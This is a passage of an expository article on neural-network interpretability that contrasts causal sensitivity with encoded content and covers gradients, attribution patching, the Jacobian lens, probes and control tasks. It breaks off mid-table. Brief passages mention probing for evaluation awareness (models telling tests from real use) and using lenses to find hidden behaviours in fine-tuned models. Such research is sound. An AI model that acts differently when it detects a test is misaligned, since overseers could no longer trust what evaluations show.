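# Causal sensitivity and represented content in reading neural networks

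## Two claims about a direction inside a network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. The network does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and much of the research is a search for directions in the space of those lists that match something a person can name, such as the sentiment of a film review or a chatbot's readiness to refuse a request. When researchers find such a direction, they claim either that pushing the network's internal numbers along it changes the output, or that the position of those numbers along it depends on whether the concept is present in the input.

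These two claims are different, though they are easy to confuse. One can be true while the other is false, even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list a layer outputs for a given input is its activation, a vector $h$ in a space with one axis per number.

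Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

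The same work explains why people study directions rather than single entries of the list. If the whole residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so no single entry is special. A direction $v$ is any vector of length one in the space, and the activation along it is the projection $v \cdot h$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in $v$ and $h$.

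After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The output $y$ below can be a single logit, such as the logit of "yes", or a difference between logits, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

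### Sensitivity

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes per unit of a very small change in another. The sensitivity of $y$ along $v$ is the derivative of $y$ as the activation moves in that direction:

$$s_v(h) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{y(h + \epsilon v) - y(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla y(h) \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla y(h)$, the gradient, is the list of derivatives of $y$ with respect to each entry of $h$. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied this quantity to human concepts and called it "conceptual sensitivity". In their main example, it measures how fast an image classifier's zebra logit rises as the activation moves towards "striped". *E-TCAV* (2026), a variant of their method, uses the same definition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form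 a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on an average of such derivatives over many prompts.

The concept enters the formula only through the choice of $v$. The rest concerns the layers after $h$, and the formula returns a number for any $v$, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues knew that a random set of images also yields a "concept" vector, so they re-learned each vector many times, typically 500, and rejected those whose scores were inconsistent.

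### Encoding

A direction $v$ encodes a concept if the projection $v \cdot h$ of the activation $h$ varies with the concept over some set of inputs. For a concept $c$ that is either present (+1) or absent (−1), this means that $v \cdot h$ has a different distribution when $c = +1$ than when $c = -1$. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict $c$ from $h$.

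This claim involves only the input and the layers up to $h$, so deleting the rest of the network would not change the probe's score. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) draw the division as two arrows, one from the input to the activation for the formation of a representation, and one from the activation to the output for its use. They write that the literature often conflates formation and use, although the two are "logically distinct".

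They also insist that a claim of either kind name the model, the layer, the concept and the set of inputs. These details can make a large difference. One of their cases is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones in its activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed only the definition of the concept, relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

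### A layer with three numbers

Suppose a concept $c$ is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. A layer holds three numbers: $h_1 = c$, $h_2 = c$, and $h_3$, which is always 0. The output is

$$y = 3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3$$

| Coordinate | Value | Sensitivity of y | Probe accuracy for c | Contribution to the output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | c | 3 | 100% | 6 |
| h₂ | c | 0 | 100% | 0 |
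| h₃ | always 0 | 5 | 50% | 0 |

The sensitivities are the coefficients in the formula. A probe can always recover $c$ from the sign of $h_1$ or of $h_2$, but a probe on $h_3$ does no better than chance because $h_3$ is always zero. The last column shows which coordinates make the output differ between the two kinds of input. The output is 3 when $c = +1$ and −3 when $c = -1$, a difference of 6. All of that difference comes from $h_1$, which changes by 2 and has a sensitivity of 3. The second coordinate also changes by 2, but it contributes nothing because its sensitivity is zero. The third contributes nothing either, despite its sensitivity of 5, because it doesn't change.

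The coordinate $h_3$ has the largest derivative in the layer but carries no information. Probe accuracy is the same for $h_1$ and $h_2$, so only the last column singles out $h_1$.

That column is what "use" means here: natural variation multiplied by sensitivity. Write $\Delta h$ for the activation when the concept is present minus the activation when it is absent. The use of the concept along $v$ is then

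$$u_v = (v \cdot \Delta h)\,(\nabla y \cdot v)$$

and if one adds this up over a full set of perpendicular directions, the total is the whole output difference. The equality is exact because $y$ is linear. In a real network the gradient itself changes as the activation moves, so the product is only a first approximation, decent for small differences and possibly bad for large ones.

Changing the size of $h_1$ can change its contribution without changing a probe's accuracy. If $h_1$ were $0.01c$ instead of $c$, a probe would still be right every time, but the contribution would fall from 6 to 0.06.

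The coordinate axes are also only one choice of directions. Another is the direction halfway between the first two axes, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe on it is always right, its sensitivity is about 2.1, and its contribution is the full 6, although half of the projection onto it comes from the inert $h_2$. The perpendicular direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same sensitivity, but the projection onto it is always zero, so it contributes nothing. "Encoded" and "used" therefore describe particular directions, and knowing that a layer encodes and uses a concept isn't enough to determine whether a given direction in it does.

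Neuroscientists face the same gap with brain recordings, because an animal may act on little or none of the information its neurons encode about a stimulus. *MINT* (2025), a toolbox for analysing such recordings, includes a measure called "intersection information", which counts only the neural information that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. It is calculated differently from the product above, but it is also zero for a signal that never affects behaviour.

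### Three ways to intervene

Researchers test claims about outputs by changing activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another run.

In the toy layer, the three interventions give different results for $h_3$. On an input with $c = -1$, steering by adding 1.2 to $h_3$ raises the output from −3 to 3, which is the model's output for $c = +1$. But ablating $h_3$ changes nothing because it is already 0, and patching only replaces one 0 with another. All three interventions work on $h_1$. Ablating it sets the output to 0 on every input, and patching in its value from a $c = +1$ run restores the full difference of 6. A successful steering experiment alone therefore cannot distinguish $h_1$ from $h_3$.

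Lee and colleagues say that a model uses a concept if a linear map can decode it from the layer and a specified intervention on the activation then produces the matching change in the output. As worded, this definition includes $h_3$, because the concept can be decoded from the layer (through $h_1$ or $h_2$) and adding 1.2 to $h_3$ produces the matching change. Defining use as a product excludes $h_3$, because one of the two factors is zero.

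### The four cases

Crossing the two claims gives four kinds of direction, always relative to one concept and one output.

A direction can be both encoding and sensitive, like $h_1$. The best-known real candidate is the refusal direction in chat models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an illustration. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that the model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. The projection onto this direction measures how far an activation leans towards refusal, and interventions along it strongly change how often the model refuses.

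Directions like $h_2$ are encoded only. The architecture makes them easy to produce because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, whether or not anything reads it again. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports what appears to be an example in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku grids and mazes. Probes could decode facts about the puzzle from the network's internal state, but ablating the probes' directions changed the network's behaviour only slightly, about as much as ablating random directions.

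The output is sensitive to a direction like $h_3$, but the direction does not represent $c$. In a real network, such a direction need not be zero. It may vary a great deal with some other concept, or respond to a kind of input that the test set lacks. In either case, it plays no part in the output difference that $c$ makes on the inputs tested.

In the remaining case, the direction has neither property, as with a fourth coordinate that is always 0 and has a weight of 0. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually comes close to this, because it is nearly perpendicular to both the gradient and the difference the concept makes.

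The same site in a network can hold decodable information without affecting the output at one layer, then affect the output at a later one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model keeps one vector for each square of the image and one summary vector for the whole image. By the middle layers, a linear probe could recover the count from the summary vector more than 90% of the time, but patching in the summary vector from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the final layers, the same patch flipped the prediction.

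Huang and Chang also found the reverse mismatch. Patching a middle-layer vector at a square with a shape on it could flip the count, although probes recovered the count from such vectors poorly. This case is less clear-cut than $h_3$. Patching inserts only values that occur naturally, so these vectors must have differed between the two images, but they did not contain an accurate count in a form that a linear probe could recover.

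### Why the two claims get run together

The simplest reason is that the same vector is often used both to detect a concept and to test its effect on the output. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a probe) to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures. They took their "striped" vector from that classifier, then computed the derivative of the zebra logit along it. In language models, as Barez and colleagues note, a steering vector can be the weight vector of a trained probe. Their definition of a feature requires its activation to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept, so calling something a feature in their sense makes both claims.

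Sometimes the same direction works for both reading a network and changing its behaviour. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes probing and steering as two uses of a single direction, and finds both competitive with far more flexible nonlinear methods in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), despite its title, starts from a probe direction that does drive behaviour.

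Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles and lengths in the space, unifies measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it with a steering vector. People tend to cite this theorem for more than it covers. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof applies only to the last layer, where a single multiplication by the unembedding matrix separates the activation from the logits. In experiments, probes and steering mostly work best in the middle layers, where many nonlinear steps remain before the output and the theorem offers no guarantee.

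## How sensitivity is measured, from one gradient to an averaged Jacobian

The simplest measurement of sensitivity uses one prompt and one output number. Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, and let $y$ be the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, applies the chain rule backwards from $y$ through the layers. One backward pass gives $\nabla y$, the gradient of $y$ with respect to the activations, at every layer and token position. This gradient determines the sensitivity of $y$ along any direction.

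The length of the gradient equals the sensitivity along the steepest direction, so it limits how much any small nudge of a given size can change the output. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each input token's influence by the length of the gradient of one word's logit with respect to that token's vector. In the open model LLaMA-3.2, the logit for describing a person as "liberal" depended most on the token "Columbia", and the logit for "conservative" depended most on "the South". These scores describe tiny changes to a token's vector, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing "Columbia" with another word, which is a large change.

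### Estimating use from two runs

A gradient contains no information about how far the activation moves when the concept changes. Attribution patching gets that from a second run. One runs the model on two prompts that differ in the concept, records the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, and computes

$$(h_B - h_A) \cdot \nabla y(h_A)$$

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post that builds on this idea, describes it as the dot product of an activation difference with a backward pass. The product estimates how much patching $h_B$ into the run on prompt A would change $y$. It also equals the sum of the use $u_v$, defined earlier, over a full set of perpendicular directions. For the layer with three numbers, the difference is $(2, 2, 0)$ and the gradient is $(3, 0, 5)$, so the estimate is 6, which is correct.

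Researchers use an estimate because real patching is slow. It requires a separate run of the model for every layer, position or direction they test, whereas two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all of them.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two activations. For example, the output $y = \min(h, 1)$ rises with $h$ up to 1 and is flat after that. At $h = 3$ the gradient is 0, so attribution patching predicts that setting $h$ to 0 will change nothing, but $y$ drops from 1 to 0. This failure is usually called saturation. At $h = 0$ the gradient is 1, so the predicted effect of raising $h$ to 3 is 3, three times the real effect. Attention can saturate in the same way. Once an attention head puts almost all its weight on one token, a small change hardly shifts the weight, though removing the signal responsible might shift it completely.

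The method of integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $h'$ to the actual value $h$, then multiplies by the difference between them:

$$(h - h') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla y\big(h' + \alpha (h - h')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The gradient of $\min(h, 1)$ is 1 on the first third of the line from 0 to 3 and 0 on the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, the true change. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees this agreement for any smooth enough output. The method requires many gradient computations instead of one, and its result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 2, it returns 0, which is correct for the change from 2 to 3 but doesn't measure the change from 0 to 3. In a real network, the points along the line may also be activations that no prompt produces.

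### Building the Jacobian lens

Attribution patching and integrated gradients both require choosing an output, and their results hold for particular inputs. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, requires no chosen output. It ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

The construction starts by nudging the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. For a small nudge the shift is linear, and the matrix that computes it is the Jacobian

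$$D_{t,t'} = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th number in the final vector with respect to the $j$-th number in the earlier one. If the residual stream has $d$ numbers, the matrix is $d \times d$.

A Jacobian from a single prompt, Gurnee and colleagues argue, mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with whatever the current prompt does with that concept. Suppose an activation represents "spider". If the prompt asks for a number of legs, a nudge towards "spider" may raise "eight", and in a story about a cellar it may raise "web". Over many prompts these particular effects should mostly fade and leave the word "spider" itself. So they average these matrices:

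$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t,t'}\big]$$

The average runs over the starting position $t$, positions $t' \geq t$, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer.

The published code differs slightly from the formula in that it sums the effects over $t'$ instead of averaging them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose activations are atypical. For sequences of equal length, summing differs from averaging over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation in the next step removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the experiments, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Each prompt takes $d$ backward passes, but this is done only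 once per model. Ten prompts were enough to give a better lens than the two older methods described below, and the other 990 improved it modestly.

To read an activation $h$, one lets $J_\ell$ stand in for all the later layers, then applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. These words are actually tokens, so a longer word such as "blackmail" appears only as its first fragment, "black". On a prompt that asks for the colour of a planet without naming the planet, the top word changed over the layers from "color" to "Mars" and then to "red". In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

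### J-lens vectors and J-space

Each word's score comes from one direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the algebra. The final normalisation divides a vector by its overall scale $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, its gain. With the gains in a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$, and with $u_w$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to word $w$, the score of $w$ before the softmax is

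$$\frac{v_w \cdot h}{r(J_\ell h)}, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top \Gamma\, u_w$$

The divisor is the same for every word, so the ranking depends only on $v_w \cdot h$, where $v_w$ is the J-lens vector of the word $w$ at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues define J-lens vectors more simply, as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, and leave the gain out of the notation. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, includes the gain where the model requires it.

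The J-lens therefore combines sensitivity with an activation. The direction $v_w$ comes from averaged derivatives, and the score $v_w \cdot h$ measures where the current activation lies along it. This resembles attribution patching with a baseline of zero and a gradient taken from other prompts. A high score means that the activation extends far along a direction that usually promotes the word. It doesn't mean that the concept affects the output on this prompt, since the derivative here may differ greatly from the average. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses J-lens readouts but denies that they are "evidence that the corresponding information is causally used". Gurnee and colleagues test for causal use separately, by swapping and ablating J-lens vectors.

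The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space. Any activation can then be written as a combination of them, usually in infinitely many ways. To get a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of combinations of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space isn't a subspace. In a plane with three J-lens vectors and $k = 1$, for instance, it consists of three rays from the origin, even though the vectors span the plane.

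The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it. A search algorithm finds this point approximately. In Claude, this component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of residual stream activations, depending on the layer. A probe can also read the part of an activation that lies outside the J-space.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Like the J-lens, two older methods turn activations into ranked words. One of them, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. It works if the model stores a concept along the same direction at that layer as at the last one, which is roughly true in late layers and less true further back. On the planet prompt, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers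 but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, where the J-lens's output was still readable.

The tuned lens also uses a fitted map for each layer, but the map is trained to predict the model's final output distribution from the middle-layer activation. On the planet prompt it produced "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower down its lists, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead. An activation that contains "Mars" and "colour" is an excellent predictor of "red", whether or not the model has looked up the colour yet, so a map trained to predict the output will produce "red" from it. There is no particular reason to expect a small nudge towards "Mars" to favour "red" when its effect is averaged over many kinds of prompts.

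The toy layer from the previous section, $y = 3h_1 + 0h_2 + 5h_3$, shows the same difference between fitting and differentiating. In the data, $h_3$ is always 0 and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so regression cannot determine which of $h_1$ and $h_2$ matters. The smallest weights that fit perfectly are $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$. They assign half the effect to $h_2$, which has none, and nothing to $h_3$, although $y$ is most sensitive to $h_3$.

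Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate step in advance. The J-lens gave the intermediate words the highest ranks on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last. When they instead scored the lenses on predicting the next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network.

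That reversal matters for interpreting *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. In GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, and refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. But a test that scores the answer favours lenses that predict the output. It doesn't show whether the J-lens can find intermediate steps in GPT-2, or whether such a small model has many to find.

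The line between a causal map and a correlational one is also less sharp than the names suggest. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a classical identity of Charles Stein's to relate the two. If the activation $h$ has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the later state is a smooth function $f(h)$ of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\; \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

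Under these assumptions, the average Jacobian equals the slope matrix of the least-squares fit.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ. For example, if $y = \min(h, 1)$ and $h$ is 0 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, the derivative is 1 at $h = 0$ and 0 at $h = 3$. The average derivative is therefore 1/2, but the least-squares line through the two points has a slope of 1/3. Yan and colleagues give a formula for this gap and find that it is smaller for layers closer to the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, think the Gaussian assumption is wrong for transformers, whose activations have heavy tails and a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same identity to motivate another lens, add that the output depends on more than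 $h$, because later layers also read other token positions, whose contents correlate with $h$. Those correlations affect the regression slope but not the derivative. The identity is therefore a reason to expect some overlap between the two kinds of map, but not to treat them as interchangeable.

### Noise in the early layers

The R-lens post gives good evidence that the lists in the first third of the network are unreadable because the lens fails there, rather than because those layers hold nothing a model could put into words. The R-lens keeps the averaging but alters the backward pass, for example by treating the scale in each normalisation as a constant, so that errors don't build up over many layers. On the token "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked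 "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000. The R-lens's advantage was absent in the smallest models tested and grew with model size.

Strictly speaking, the R-lens no longer measures sensitivity, because its modified derivatives aren't the true effects of a small change. Yet on most models, ablating its directions hurt accuracy more than ablating J-lens directions did. This can happen because an ablation is a large change, and an exact local derivative can predict the effect of a large change badly, as the example of $\min(h, 1)$ showed.

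### What the average keeps

The average of many matrices may not resemble any of them. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models and found that the mean Jacobian stretched directions in a visibly different pattern from the individual ones. They then asked which directions remain after averaging.

Fix a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, and nudge along it in many contexts. In each context the nudge has an effect on the final residual stream one token later, two tokens later, and so on. The lens weight of $v$ is the length of $J_\ell v$, the averaged effect, and Ostrow and colleagues split it into a product:

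$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of the effect, regardless of direction. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how well the effects at different distances along the text agree within one context. It is 0 if they cancel and 1 if they all point the same way. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same agreement between contexts. The product is exact because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator of the factor before it.

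Cancellation can hide a large effect. In the table, each direction changes one output number, in two equally common contexts, with perfect lag coherence.

| Direction | Effect in context 1 | Effect in context 2 | Magnitude | Context coherence | Lens weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +4 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | +4 | −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| R | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Direction P has the largest effect in both contexts, but its effects cancel in the average. A direction for "this claim is true" might behave the same way, raising "yes" relative to "no" after "Is it true that…" and lowering it after "Is it false that…". The gradient on either prompt would reveal this direction. A low lens weight is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no influence, while a high one shows that nudges along it have a consistent effect on average.

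Effects can also cancel along the text. The topic of a document changes slowly, so a nudge towards it affects many later tokens in the same way. Information about word type changes with nearly every word, so its effects can cancel when averaged over positions. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" came top of the J-lens readout in the middle of the word "crookedly". Ostrow and colleagues explain that a concept held throughout a task is coherent across positions, which the lens favours. This explanation fits the result, but it was proposed afterwards. To pick up faster-changing information, they propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave instead of equally.

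None of the three factors depends on how much the activation varies along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of activation variance. Their proof uses two directions, one with steady effects and one whose effects flip sign and cancel when averaged. The lens selects the steady direction whatever the activations are. If the variance along it is $\beta$ and the variance along the other is 1, its share is $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so $\beta = 0.01$ gives about 1% and $\beta = 99$ gives 99%, with no change to the Jacobians. This generalizes the example of the coordinate $h_3$, which has a high derivative but no variation. Given this result, the 10% ceiling on the J-space is unsurprising, but 90% would have been equally possible.

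To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state is visible only through its outputs. Three independent states each moved around a ring, and the tokens revealed their positions only some of the time, so that a good predictor had to carry its best guess forward. Each factor had its own control:

- The chance that a state survived from one step to the next set the magnitude. It was 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95.
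- The speed around a ring of eight places set the lag coherence. At four places per step, a state moves to the opposite side each time, so its effects alternate in sign.
- An extra signal in the tokens that sometimes flipped the displayed state set the context coherence.

The theory predicts the order in which the J-lens picks out the three states. With magnitude as the control, the order was right in every training run. With speed as the control, it was right in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one at the second. The context test also gave the predicted order, but with more noise. The state that should have had a context coherence of 0 scored much higher in the transformers, and several lens directions matched other patterns in the task, such as whether the current token revealed anything.

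This is decent support for the three-factor account in networks whose correct internal variables are known, but the account remains a conjecture for large models. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models on an easy task, and for transformers they predict only the order of the states, not the sizes of the factors. Their theory also concerns the directions that $J_\ell$ stretches most, while each J-lens vector mixes those directions, weighting each by how well its effect aligns with one word.

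Positions don't contribute equally to the average either. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some paired a position with itself or a close neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Keeping only the top 10 to 20% of positions by this measure improved the readouts.

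Petrowitsch and colleagues use the J++-lens to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to bring out known intermediate words on labelled tasks. This weighting reintroduces some of the supervision that the original lens avoided, so a J++-lens direction depends partly on sensitivity and partly on which weights best brought out the right concepts.

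### How the choice of norm changes the ranking

The lens weight $\|J_\ell v\|$ is a length in the final residual stream, before the normalisation and unembedding that produce the output. Ostrow and colleagues mention that other norms (measures of length) would be reasonable, and the choice can change which directions look influential.

Part of the problem arises even for a single word. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to study AI agents, notes that averaging Jacobians of the residual stream isn't the same as averaging derivatives of logits, because the effect of the normalisation depends on the context. Suppose a nudge shifts the final stream towards a word by +1 in a context where the scale $r$ is 1, and by −2 in a context where $r$ is 10. The average shift is −0.5. Dividing each shift by its scale, held fixed, gives logit changes of +1 and −0.2, which average +0.4. Reading the effect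 from the J-lens vector would therefore give the wrong sign, since the nudge raises the word's score on average.

The gain also matters when sensitivity is measured across all words. Direction A might move one coordinate of the final stream by 1, while direction B moves another by 10. If the gain on B's coordinate is 30 times smaller, B's effect is ten times A's before the gain is applied but a third of A's afterward.

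The open model Gemma-4-31B has gains about this uneven, and an exploratory analysis of its averaged Jacobians had this problem. When the analysis measured influence by length in the final stream, a few directions appeared to have nearly all of it, but steering along them changed the output very little. Including the gain removed most of the distortion, as did dropping the eight most extreme coordinates.

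Measuring length over the logits caused a different problem. The top early-layer directions now slightly changed the logits of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the sample text. A length over logits counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including those with practically no chance of coming next. It is nonzero even when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

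One remedy is to measure the change in the probabilities themselves with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its gradient is zero at the starting point, where the divergence is at its minimum, so Liu and colleagues use the second-order term in the expansion. For a small change $\delta z$ in the logits, the divergence is about half the variance of $\delta z$ across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. This is almost zero when only the logits of very unlikely tokens change, and exactly zero when all logits rise equally. In their tests on six language models and two datasets, the two variants based on the whole output distribution or its sharpness identified influential input tokens significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. After the Gemma analysis switched to the square root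 of the KL divergence, steering along its leading middle-layer directions had recognisable effects. One direction moved a text about an English village between manor-house history and economic growth.

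## How encoded content is measured with probes and dictionaries

Researchers usually train a linear probe to test whether an activation encodes a concept. Gradients and lenses instead show what the later layers do with the activation.

### Training and scoring a probe

Training starts with labelled examples, such as restaurant reviews with the label 1 if they praise the service and 0 if they complain about it. The researcher runs the model on each review and records the activation $h$ at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The probe consists of a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and its score for a review is

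$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

The simplest choice of $w$ is the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation for praise minus the average for complaints. Logistic regression instead adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores best predict the training labels. The two directions can differ a lot. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that two classes can have distant averages along a direction and still overlap heavily if the activations within each class also vary widely along it.

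A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by luck, so researchers have to evaluate it on examples held out from training. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 0.01 doesn't change it.

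*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a typical probing study, looks for a direction that separates prompts that test a model from prompts in ordinary use. It builds the direction at each layer from only 16 pairs of prompts, tests it on four separate datasets, and compares it with a random direction. Reading the last token worked best in the middle or later layers of five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the same method was near chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports scores averaged over all the prompt's tokens for that model. A low score can result from reading the wrong token.

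A high score on held-out data shows that a probe can recover the label from activations at a particular place in the network, on inputs like those in the test set. This is a weaker claim than saying that the probe's direction measures the concept.

### Control tasks

A probe may learn the labelling task itself instead of detecting what the model represents. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns or verbs. Most words are nearly always one or the other, so a probe that can identify the word could memorise each word's label, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

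In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. It gives each word a random label, keeping the labels as common as they are in the real task. "Dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar.

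Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to follow 12 linguistic concepts through 19 stages of training in two small language models. At each stage they also measured a form of sensitivity, namely how much of the next-token loss gradient lay in the directions the probe used, after subtracting the result for a control task. Its first clear peak came before the point where decodability rose fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. For parts of speech, sensitivity then declined even though the concept stayed decodable. So even a properly controlled probe score can stay high while the loss becomes relatively less sensitive to the directions the probe uses.

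### Probes that follow something else

A probe can also read the right kind of information and still mix two concepts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that AUROC can't detect this. Let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

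$s_2$ is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most $\alpha$ for every other review, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food changes $s_2$ and not $s_1$. Klein calls $N$ a nuisance, meaning an attribute distinct from the target that may be correlated with it.

To see how much this matters in practice, Klein trained 70 ordinary probes per setting on each of two language models, varying the layer and the fitting method. In the main condition, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. Klein then tested the probes on edited texts in which only the nuisance had changed, and divided the average shift in score by the score gap between the two target classes. A result of 0 means the edit had no net effect, and 1 means it moved the score as far as a real change of class would. The table covers only probes whose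 AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen2.5-7B / Gemma-2-9B) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
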